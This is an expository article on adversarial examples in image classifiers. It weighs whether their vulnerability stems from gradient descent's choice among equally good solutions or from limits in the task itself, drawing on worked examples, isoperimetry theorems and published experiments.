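# Whether adversarial vulnerability is a property of the training process or of the learned function

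## What does it mean to say that training, or the function, is at fault?

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer, although the correct answer stays the same. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. They made pairs of images that people could not tell apart but that some of the best image classifiers of the day labeled differently. Random noise of the same size rarely changes the label. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) called it a paradox that a network separates its classes very well on ordinary images, yet almost every image of one class lies a tiny step away from a point that the network assigns to another.

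The cause of adversarial vulnerability is still in dispute. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote that the field has struggled "even to fully understand why these vulnerabilities exist", and that robustness to small bounded changes remains largely unsolved. Some researchers blame training, arguing that many networks fit the data and gradient descent happens to end at a fragile one. Others hold that any function that performed the task, or any function such a network could learn, would be fragile too.

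### How a classifier gets its weights

A two-class classifier turns an input $x$ into a number, the score $f_\theta(x)$, and answers +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. Here $\theta$ denotes the adjustable parameters, or weights. A neural network computes the score in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. In a ReLU network, this function outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. An image is a list of pixel values, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per value. The decision boundary is the set of points in this space where the score is zero.

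Training chooses $\theta$ by lowering a loss on $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$. A common choice is the mean logistic loss,

$$L(\theta)=\frac{\ell(m_1)+\dots+\ell(m_n)}{n},\qquad \ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}),$$

where $m_i=y_i f_\theta(x_i)$ is the score of example $i$ multiplied by its label. The loss is small when every score has the right sign and is far from zero. Computed on unaltered examples only, this is the clean objective. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, $\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\nabla L(\theta_{t-1})$. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, because it is easier to analyse.

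Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. The loss does not distinguish between them, but a given algorithm reaches only some of them, a tendency researchers call implicit bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the work on it, most of which was done to explain why trained networks do well on new, unaltered data when so many of the available solutions would do badly. The same tendency could lead toward robust solutions or away from them.

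### How to measure vulnerability

Whether a function counts as vulnerable depends on how much the adversary may change the input. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. The $\ell_2$ norm measures the overall length of the change, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel. Rando and colleagues give 8/255 as a typical limit for images, which lets each pixel value move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

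Write $D$ for the distribution of inputs, $h$ for the classifier and $c(x)$ for the correct label of $x$. Clean risk and robust risk are then

$$R(h)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[h(x)\neq c(x)\right],$$

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\text{some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \text{ gives } h(x+\delta)\neq c(x)\right].$$

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus these quantities. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the adversary can leave the input unchanged.

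The formula for robust risk compares the classifier's answer on the altered input, $h(x+\delta)$, with the correct label of the original, $c(x)$. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found two other comparisons in the literature. One compares $h(x+\delta)$ with $h(x)$, which checks only whether the prediction changed. The other compares it with $c(x+\delta)$, the correct label of the altered input. They recommend $c(x+\delta)$ because it alone guarantees that a counted error is a real mistake. If an alteration really turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, a classifier that answers 8 is right, yet the formula above counts an error. The three comparisons led to significantly different results on a simple family of logical rules over random bits.

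For photographs and small budgets, the difference mostly disappears because the correct label stays the same throughout the budget, so all three comparisons agree on inputs that the classifier gets right. Using $c(x)$ is also practical because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, labels for the perturbed points are usually unavailable.

Robustness can also be measured without fixing a budget, using the robust radius. This is the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's answer, or the distance from the input to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with score $w\cdot x$, it is $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. No such formula exists for a deep network, so researchers search for adversarial examples instead. The standard search, projected gradient descent, works much as training does, except that the weights stay fixed and the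 pixels change. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, takes a step that raises the loss, brings the result back inside the budget if it has left it, and repeats. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, run 50 such steps from five starting points. A better search might succeed where this one fails, so robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper bound on the true figure.

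The gap between accuracy on unaltered images and on adversarially altered ones can be very large. In 2018 Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn noted in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that the best defence then known against $\ell_\infty$ changes of about a hundredth of the pixel range had below 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ordinary networks exceeded 95% on the unaltered images.

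Szegedy and colleagues also found that a perturbation made against one network often fools another that has a different number of layers or was trained on a different set of images. Researchers now call this transfer. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) draws the usual inference, that adversarial examples exploit something in the data distribution or the learning process, and not merely the quirks of one set of weights. The inference seems right but limited, because two separately trained networks typically share a task, a broad type of architecture and a training algorithm, and transfer doesn't show which of the three matters.

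### What would have to change?

The formula for robust risk contains the classifier, the distribution, the correct labels and the perturbation budget, but no term for training. If one laboratory reaches a function by gradient descent and another types in the same weights by hand, the two classifiers have the same robust accuracy. Nobody disputes that vulnerability is a property of the function in this trivial sense.

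Quite a few published explanations describe only the learned function. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists explanations that attribute vulnerability to the geometry of high-dimensional boundaries, local linearity, large singular values in the weight matrices (which let a layer stretch some directions a lot) and large derivatives of the output with respect to the input. These may all describe fragile networks accurately. But saying that the output changes fast around an input is close to saying that the boundary is near, and it leaves open why training produced such a function and whether a better one was available.

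Local linearity is an example of a property that can describe a function without causing its vulnerability. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that a linear score is fragile in high dimension because many tiny pixel changes, each aligned with its weight, add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score is also a sum over the same pixels. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, with some added noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. The $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, and looked no fainter. They also built a linear problem with 10,000 pixels and no adversarial examples, in which one half of each image is noise and the other half is plain black or plain white.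 Vulnerability depends on the ratio $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$, which neither linearity nor dimension determines alone.

The dispute is about what causes the vulnerability, meaning what would have to change, with everything else held fixed, for it to go away. Bubeck and colleagues offered four mutually exclusive possibilities: no robust classifier exists; one exists, but finding it takes too much data; the data suffice, but the computation is intractable; or we haven't found the right algorithm yet. A slightly different division is more useful here because it treats the form of the network as a separate category.

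The first possible cause is the task itself. The classes may be so close together, or the inputs spread out in such a way, that every accurate function has a boundary near most inputs. In that case, no choice of network or training method can produce a classifier that is both accurate and robust. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) examines this possibility. Bubeck and colleagues point out that people seem to classify natural images robustly with few errors, which is evidence against it for those images.

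A robust function may exist but lie outside the function class, the set of functions that the chosen architecture can compute. The remedy would then be a larger or different network. Bubeck and colleagues interpret an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in roughly this way. The task was to distinguish points on a sphere from points on a larger one with the same centre, and state-of-the-art networks had adversarial examples at most points. A classifier that measures the distance from the centre is robust and easy to build, so on this reading the difficulty comes from the network structure rather than the task.

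The function class may instead contain robust functions that the learner cannot identify because it has too few examples or too little computing power. More data or computation would fix this, at least in principle.

The remaining possibility is that the fault lies in which of several equally good solutions the algorithm reaches. Here the data, the architecture and the clean loss are all compatible with a robust classifier, but training ends at a different one. Changing the starting weights, the update rule or the length of training would be enough to fix this. Changing the objective to favour robust solutions would also work, so it is partly a matter of taste whether to fault the algorithm for the solution it reached or the clean objective for not favouring a robust one.

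Some theories locate the fault in more than one of these places. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traces vulnerability to patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. This is a claim about both the data and what the clean objective rewards. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not involve such patterns. If so, a single network could be vulnerable for more than one reason. The candidates exclude one another only for a fixed task, budget and level of accuracy. For example, it may be that no classifier withstands large changes to an image and that the algorithm is to blame for failures under small ones.

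### Two points, two classifiers

A case small enough to solve by hand separates the algorithm's choice from the other candidates. Take two training points in the plane, $(1,0)$ with label +1 and $(-1,0)$ with label −1, and a linear classifier without bias, whose score is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Both points get the score $w_1$ once it is multiplied by their label, so any weights with $w_1>0$ classify them correctly. The robust radius is the same at both points:

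$$r=\frac{w_1}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}.$$

Weights $(1,0)$ give a vertical boundary and a radius of 1, the largest possible. Weights $(1,10)$ give a radius of $1/\sqrt{101}$, about 0.0995. Both classifiers label the clean examples correctly, and they have exactly the same loss because $w_2$ multiplies a coordinate that is zero in both examples. For weights $(1,10)$, the boundary point nearest to $(1,0)$ is $(0.990,-0.099)$, so almost all of the perturbation needed to reach the boundary is in the second coordinate, which never varies in the data.

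Now train. The mean logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-w_1})$, so its derivative with respect to $w_2$ is zero and gradient flow never moves $w_2$ from its starting value. Writing $w$ for $w_1$,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{w}},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad w+e^{w}=t+\text{constant}.$$

Starting from $(1,10)$, the constant is $1+e$, about 3.72. The radius improves only because $w$ grows relative to the second coordinate, 10. A radius of 0.9 requires $w=9/\sqrt{0.19}$, about 20.6, and $e^{20.6}$ is close to a billion.

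| Robust radius | First weight $w$ | Training time $t$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0995 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | about 320 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 20.6 | about 9 × 10⁸ | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.99 | 70.2 | about 3 × 10³⁰ | about 3 × 10⁻³¹ |

With a step size of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent would need around nine billion steps to reach 0.9. If it starts from $(0,0)$ instead, $w_2$ stays at zero, so the radius is 1 as soon as $w$ is positive. The two runs differ only in their starting weights and have the same data, loss, classifier form and update rule.

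Tanay and Griffin had already described the general geometry. Tilting a linear boundary toward a direction in which the data have no variance shrinks every score by the same factor but changes no classification. The boundary can come arbitrarily close to the data this way. If the data vary slightly in that direction, few classifications change. In their example, the variance along the tilt is a millionth of the variance across it, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle reclassifies 0.2% of the data.

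Given unlimited time, both runs in the two-point example converge to the same direction, because gradient flow on a linear classifier tends to the direction that separates the training points by the widest possible gap. Here, that direction is the robust one. Vardi notes that gradient descent generally approaches it with an error that shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps, and that good accuracy on new data doesn't require waiting for convergence. Someone who watches only clean accuracy therefore has no reason to keep training once that accuracy is good.

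Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, found a similar delay with ordinary random starting weights, so the delay does not depend on starting with a weight of 10. They trained a network of two ReLU units on the points −1 and 1 on a line, where the best boundary is at 0. Gradient descent reaches that boundary in the limit, but from almost every start that already classifies both points correctly, the shortfall in the radius shrinks only like $1/\ln t$. Under a standard initialisation the boundary starts at 0, but unequal starting weights move it away early in training, and it then returns slowly. In about a tenth of the successful runs, the imbalance was large enough that coming within 0.01 of the best radius would need a combined weight of about 100, and the weights grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps.

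Calling $(1,10)$ the fragile classifier assumes that the correct label just beside the point $(1,0)$ is still +1. Two examples cannot establish that. If the true rule were the sign of $x_1+10x_2$, the nearby point $(0.98,-0.11)$ would belong to class −1, and the classifier with weights $(1,0)$ would misclassify it. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the general point for linear classifiers that adversarial examples can exist when the learned weights point in a different direction from the true ones, even if the learned classifier has the larger margin.

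The example shows that training on the same data with the same loss can produce classifiers with very different robustness, but it settles nothing about deep networks. It gives no reason to think that real image data allow a robust solution. It also puts the bad weight in by hand, and only experiments can show how much of a deep network's vulnerability remains from its random start. The example may also mislead about long training, because its classifier converges to the robust one, though slowly. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that some two-layer ReLU networks converge to a non-robust solution even though a robust network fits the same examples.

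## Must every accurate classifier have adversarial examples?

Gradient descent is to blame for a fragile classifier only if a robust one exists. In 2018 several groups proved theorems that apply to every classifier, however it was trained. They showed that if the inputs follow certain distributions and the classifier misclassifies a few of them, almost every input lies close to a misclassified one. The proofs rest on how probability behaves in high-dimensional spaces and use no facts about neural networks.

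### Why a few errors can be close to everything

Suppose each input is a list of $d$ independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, and a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. Call the set of errors $E$, and let $E_r$ be the set of all points within $\ell_2$ distance $r$ of an error. The probability of $E_r$ depends on the shape of $E$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality identifies the shape that keeps errors farthest from everything else. It is a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, state the inequality as

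$$\Pr(E)=\Phi(a)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr(E_r)\ge\Phi(a+r),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $t$.

An error rate of 1% gives $\Phi(a)=0.01$, so $a=-2.33$. Setting $r=2.33$ makes the right-hand side $\Phi(0)=1/2$. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within 2.33 of an error, whatever the number of dimensions. The distance between two random inputs, however, grows with dimension. Their difference has $d$ independent coordinates of variance 2, so its length is close to $\sqrt{2d}$, or about 78 for $d=3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

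The half-space shows how both figures can be right. Suppose the classifier errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. For a typical input this coordinate is near 0, so an adversary can cause an error by raising it by about 2.33. Nearly all the distance between two inputs comes from the other 3,071 coordinates, which don't affect the distance to an error. A random change of length 2.33 spreads over all the coordinates and typically moves the first by about 0.04, so it rarely causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast between random and chosen changes in image classifiers.

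Reducing the error rate helps, but slowly:

| Error rate | At least half of inputs lie within | At least 99% lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| One in a trillion | 7.03 | 9.36 |

This behaviour is called concentration of measure. In a concentrated space, any set with at least half the probability lies close to nearly every other point.

### Other distributions

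*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that concentration is enough, without knowledge of the best shape. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of probability that can lie farther than $b$ from a set of probability at least one half. The paper proves that if the error rate exceeds $\alpha(b)$, more than half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error.

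The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half of the inputs lie farther than $b$ from every error, and call this set $S$. By the definition of $\alpha$, all but a share $\alpha(b)$ of the probability lies within $b$ of $S$. The errors have a share larger than $\alpha(b)$, so at least one error lies within $b$ of a point in $S$, which contradicts the choice of $S$. Therefore, more than half of the inputs lie within $b$ of an error. With a further budget $b_2$, all but a share $\alpha(b_2)$ of the inputs lie within $b + b_2$ of an error.

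This result covers any input made of $n$ independent components, where distance is the number of components that change. With 10,000 components and a 1% error rate, a known concentration bound implies that at least half of the inputs are within about 230 changes of a misclassified input. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question of whether real images are concentrated to later work.

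Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, widened the result to classes whose distribution $\mu$ satisfies Talagrand's inequality,

$$W_2(\nu,\mu)\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}\quad\text{for every distribution }\nu.$$

Here $W_2$ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn $\mu$ into $\nu$, and KL is a standard measure of how much $\nu$ differs from $\mu$. Take $\nu$ to be $\mu$ restricted to the errors. Then KL equals $\ln(1/\text{error rate})$, so one can move every input of the class to an error at a root-mean-square distance of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\text{error rate})}$. With $\sigma=1$ and a 1% error rate, the bound is 3.03. This is slightly weaker than the exact Gaussian figure but holds for many more distributions, including uniform distributions on spheres, Gaussians with correlated coordinates, and smooth transformations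 of either. For a Gaussian, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the direction where the data vary most, which matters a great deal for real images.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, applied isoperimetry to the random weights of untrained networks instead of to the inputs. Another result, the law of robustness, relates robustness to the number of parameters when the inputs satisfy an isoperimetric inequality.

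### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, tested the theory on trained networks. It used the task described earlier, with spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The researchers proved that for any classifier with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the dimension. Each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so this bound is essentially the Gaussian result in smaller units.

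They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search that moved only along the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the theorem would allow an average distance of at most about 0.23, somewhat more than the 0.18 found for this network.

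Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters showed the same relationship between error rate and distance as a much simpler one. The error rate therefore largely explains the fragility on this task, which leaves the question of why any errors remain.

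The simplest of their designs gives a clue. It squares its hidden units, and after a rotation of the input its decision boundary is

$$\alpha_1z_1^2+\dots+\alpha_{500}z_{500}^2=1.$$

The network classifies every point correctly exactly when each coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, about 0.59, and 1. It met this condition when trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, but after training on a million points, most of its coefficients were outside the range. The second network still made no errors on 20 million random points, because on a typical point the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An adversary can undo this cancellation by shifting the point toward coordinates whose coefficients are wrong in the same direction.

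In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but the loss on the worst points rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the search found adversarial examples again. Training had moved the network away from a perfect classifier that it could represent. The researchers attribute this to the loss function, which does not directly track accuracy.

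*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust way to solve the task, which compares a test point with the training points. In high dimension, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is farther than that from nearly everything. If one links every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, inner points have many links and outer points have none. A small change to the test point does not change this pattern. The theorem for the spheres is compatible with all these robust classifiers because it applies only to classifiers that make errors.

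### Classifiers that make no errors

The theorems so far give no bound for a perfect classifier, because it has no errors for an input to be near. Two other results avoid this restriction by counting as adversarial any change in the classifier's answer, or any answer that differs from the original label. The definition matters even for the spheres. A classifier that compares a point's length with 1.15 makes no errors on either sphere, so no perturbation, however large, can move a point to an error on its sphere. But every point on the spheres is 0.15 from a place where the answer changes.

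Fawzi and colleagues assume that a generator $g$ produces each image from a list $z$ of standard normal numbers, and that $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L$. Any division of the images into classes is then also a division of the space of $z$, where the Gaussian inequality applies. If no class has more than half of the images, the share whose answer changes within a distance $\eta$ is at least

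$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

For $\eta=2L$ this is 83%. The generator could also produce the altered image. Under the same assumptions, two classifiers that nearly always agree must share many of their adversarial perturbations, so the data alone could explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers.

The main theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* concerns images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so that each image is a point in a cube. Let $U$ be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, and suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume to that class. With a misprint in the exponent corrected, the probability that a random image of the class is misclassified, or lies within $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of a different answer, is at least

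$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If the class fills the cube evenly, $U=1$ and a budget of 1 reaches more than 99% of its images. By comparison, two random points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions are about 22.6 apart.

Both theorems apply to every way of dividing the images into classes, including the correct one, so neither requires the classifier to make errors. If images met the assumptions with a small enough $L$ or $U$, the correct label of most images would therefore also change within a small distance. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small perturbations can fool people too, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional $z$.

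Some theorems guarantee that, for any classifier, most images are close to one that the classifier labels differently. The correct labelling is itself a classifier, so the theorems can't guarantee this for changes too small to alter the correct label of most images. They therefore can't explain why networks fail under changes that people barely notice. This objection doesn't apply to theorems that start from a classifier's errors, because a classifier can make errors even where small changes don't affect the correct label.

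The cube theorem is also weak for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. If a classifier only checks whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, an adversary must push that pixel across 0.5 to change the answer, and changing other pixels as well doesn't help. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* notes that examples of this general kind make its bound nearly tight, so a better proof could not improve it much.

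### Do real images meet the assumptions?

The limit that the error-based theorems place on robustness depends on how widely the data spread, and real images spread much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues tested how much robustness this allows on MNIST, a set of 28×28 images of handwritten digits. They took a half-space along the direction of greatest variance, containing 1% of the images, and found that the average distance from an image to this set was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The half-space was not the error set of any classifier, so this doesn't prove that a classifier could achieve 6.59, but it does show that an error rate near 1% does not explain a distance of 1.3.

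A region can also contain few images yet lie close to the data. A half-space along a direction of low variance contained only 0.01% of the images, but its average distance from them was 0.084. It has the same geometry as Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, which passes very close to the data but misclassifies few images.

Networks also fall far short of the robustness limit that Fawzi and colleagues calculated for CIFAR-10. They fitted a generator with 100 latent numbers to the dataset and estimated its smoothness. The resulting bound implies that, for a quarter of the images, a perturbation of at most 10% of the typical image's length must be able to change the answer. For a standard network, the actual figure was 0.02%, five hundred times smaller. Adversarial training, which trains on perturbed examples, raised it to 0.2%. The true limit may be lower than 10%, because they doubt that the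 bound is tight in image space. Even so, the gap is large enough that the networks' vulnerability could have another cause.

Dohmatob sees the evidence as more favourable to the theorems. As the attack budget grew, a network's robust accuracy on MNIST fell slowly and then suddenly, as the theory predicts for concentrated data. This is weak support, because one network can show such a drop even if the data don't make it inevitable for every other classifier.

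The cube theorem depends on $U$, which can be enormous. Suppose a class fills a smaller cube in which each of the 3,072 pixel values is limited to half its range. The smaller cube's volume is $2^{-3072}$, so the class's density is $2^{3072}$. The bound is then negative, and the theorem gives no guarantee, for every budget below about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the full cube.

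The same inequality also gives a necessary condition for robustness. Let $\gamma=\varepsilon^2/n$ be the mean squared change per pixel value. The images of a class that are robust to all changes of this size must fit into a set whose volume is at most about $e^{-\pi\gamma n}$. A classifier can therefore be robust on most of the class only if most of the class fits into a set that small.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved a general form of this condition in 2023, along with a partial converse. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) summarises both results. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension, at a rate that depends on the budget. If the classes are packed in this way and are also far enough apart, a robust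 classifier exists. Pal and colleagues called such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure makes robustness harder. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localised".

They also estimated how localised real images are. For each class in three image collections, they aligned a box with the directions in which the images vary, made it just large enough to hold all of them, and calculated $\lambda=-\ln(\text{volume})/n$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96. It also rose with resolution in the other two collections, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures.

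The cube theorem gives a useful bound only if $\pi\gamma$ is at least about as large as $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.80$, pixels must typically change by about half their full range. The changes that fooled the networks in the study mostly had a mean squared size between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so $\pi\gamma$ was thousands of times too small.

The exact values of $\lambda$ are uncertain. Fitting a box in 27,648 dimensions takes at least that many images, and the researchers had only a few hundred to a few thousand per class, so they added flipped, rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies. A limited sample probably understates how far a class extends, especially at the higher resolutions, so the increase in $\lambda$ may be partly an artefact. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the theorem's conclusion to follow. A more serious limitation is that localisation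 is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The sufficient condition also requires separation between the classes, which these estimates do not measure.

### Does resolution make the problem worse?

Networks trained on high-resolution photographs are easier to fool than networks trained on small digits, but the higher dimension of the photographs does not by itself explain the difference. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* tests the effect of dimension by replacing each MNIST pixel with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels. The paper proves that the best achievable $\ell_2$ robustness then grows by exactly a factor of $b$. The $\ell_2$ norm of the image grows by the same factor, so robustness relative to the norm is unchanged.

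Ordinary networks nevertheless became much less robust on the enlarged digits, which the paper attributes to the weakness of the training process. With adversarial training, the tolerable perturbation doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. Dimension also does not explain why networks are easier to fool on some datasets than on others. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values and digits enlarged to 56×56 have 3,136, but networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. The paper's explanation is that CIFAR-10 images are more varied and less tightly packed, which would make the task harder.

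Copying pixels adds no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank high-resolution images to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400. They used 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of seed, 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes, and 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task was to identify the generator. They trained four types of network on each dataset at each size, once with no defence, once with adversarial training, and once with each of two kinds of image clean-up before classification, for a total of 192 networks. For each network they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

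Higher resolution made the networks easier to fool by this measure. From 64×64 to 400×400, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size shrank by a factor of 15 on seeds, about 6 on food and over 20 on generated pictures. Part of this drop comes from measuring the change per pixel. On the seeds, the total $\ell_2$ length of the change rose from about 2.9 to 4.6. But the image's own $\ell_2$ length grows roughly in proportion to its width, which increased by a factor of 6.25, so the change became smaller relative to the image.

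The study leaves open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause this decline. A simple construction suggests that the images don't make it inevitable. A robust classifier for 64×64 images can also classify 256×256 images if each 4×4 block of pixels is averaged first. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared size of a change, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The combined classifier is therefore at least as robust, per pixel, as the small one.

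On the seeds, the best 64×64 network tolerated a mean squared change of $6.7\times10^{-4}$, while the best network trained at 256×256 tolerated $7.4\times10^{-5}$. If the small network works equally well on block averages, applying it to larger images averaged down to 64×64 would give a classifier with nine times the tolerance, so the number of pixels did not make the loss of robustness unavoidable. That classifier would have only the small network's clean accuracy, which was typically lower, so some robustness may have been lost in exchange for better accuracy.

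Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong answer. They extended the cube theorem to show that, if the classes have bounded density and every answer occupies a fixed share of the cube, the extra change a targeted attack needs becomes negligible as dimension grows. In the experiments, a targeted attack on the seed networks needed on average 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64×64, and 2.3 times at 400×400. On food the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On generated pictures it fell at first but ended at 3.9, above its starting value of 3.5. The theorem may describe the trend on seeds and food, but it can't explain that trend, because the same researchers had shown that real images violate its density assumption.

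### Where the inevitability claim holds

A robust classifier can exist even for high-dimensional Gaussian data. Take two classes in 3,072 dimensions, each a standard Gaussian, with centres 20 apart. A flat boundary halfway between them misclassifies about one in $10^{23}$ inputs, and half of the inputs lie at least 10 from it. However, if a classifier errs on 1% of a class, at least half of that class lies within 2.33 of an error. On such data, every classifier with an ordinary error rate is therefore fragile, and no training method can remove the fragility without making errors extraordinarily rare. The same holds, with different constants, for spheres and the other concentrated distributions. If the centres are only 2 apart, the best possible error rate is 16%, and the task itself rules out robustness to changes much larger than 1.

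Nobody has shown that every accurate classifier of natural images must have adversarial examples at the small perturbation sizes that fool ordinary networks. The known upper limits on robustness are either far above what networks achieve or uninformative. Whether robust classifiers exist for these images depends on how far apart the classes are, which researchers can measure directly.

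## Can a robust and a non-robust classifier fit the same data equally well?

"Equally well" can mean that two classifiers have the same training loss, the same accuracy on new, unaltered inputs, or the highest clean accuracy any classifier could reach on the whole distribution. Equal training loss is easy to achieve because it restricts a classifier only at the training examples, and it is all that the two-point example showed. If the robust alternative matches a fragile network only on the training examples, it may be useless on new images, and avoiding it is not a flaw in the training algorithm.

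### How far apart are the classes?

If two images are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, an adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ cannot change them into the same image. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs sorted into broad classes such as dog and bird).

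| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget | Training distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

Every distance is more than twice the perturbation budget. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, this holds only after removing a few bad examples, such as identical images with different labels.

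Yang and colleagues also proved that separation guarantees an accurate and robust classifier. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, define

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\text{distance from }x\text{ to the nearest image of class }i}{r},$$

and answer with the class whose $f_i$ is smallest. An image of class $y$ has $f_y=0$, and every other $f_j$ is at least 2. Moving the image by less than $r$ changes each of these values by less than 1, so $f_y$ stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The answer therefore doesn't change. In the terms of the paper, $f$ is locally Lipschitz, because near the data its values change at a rate of at most $1/r$.

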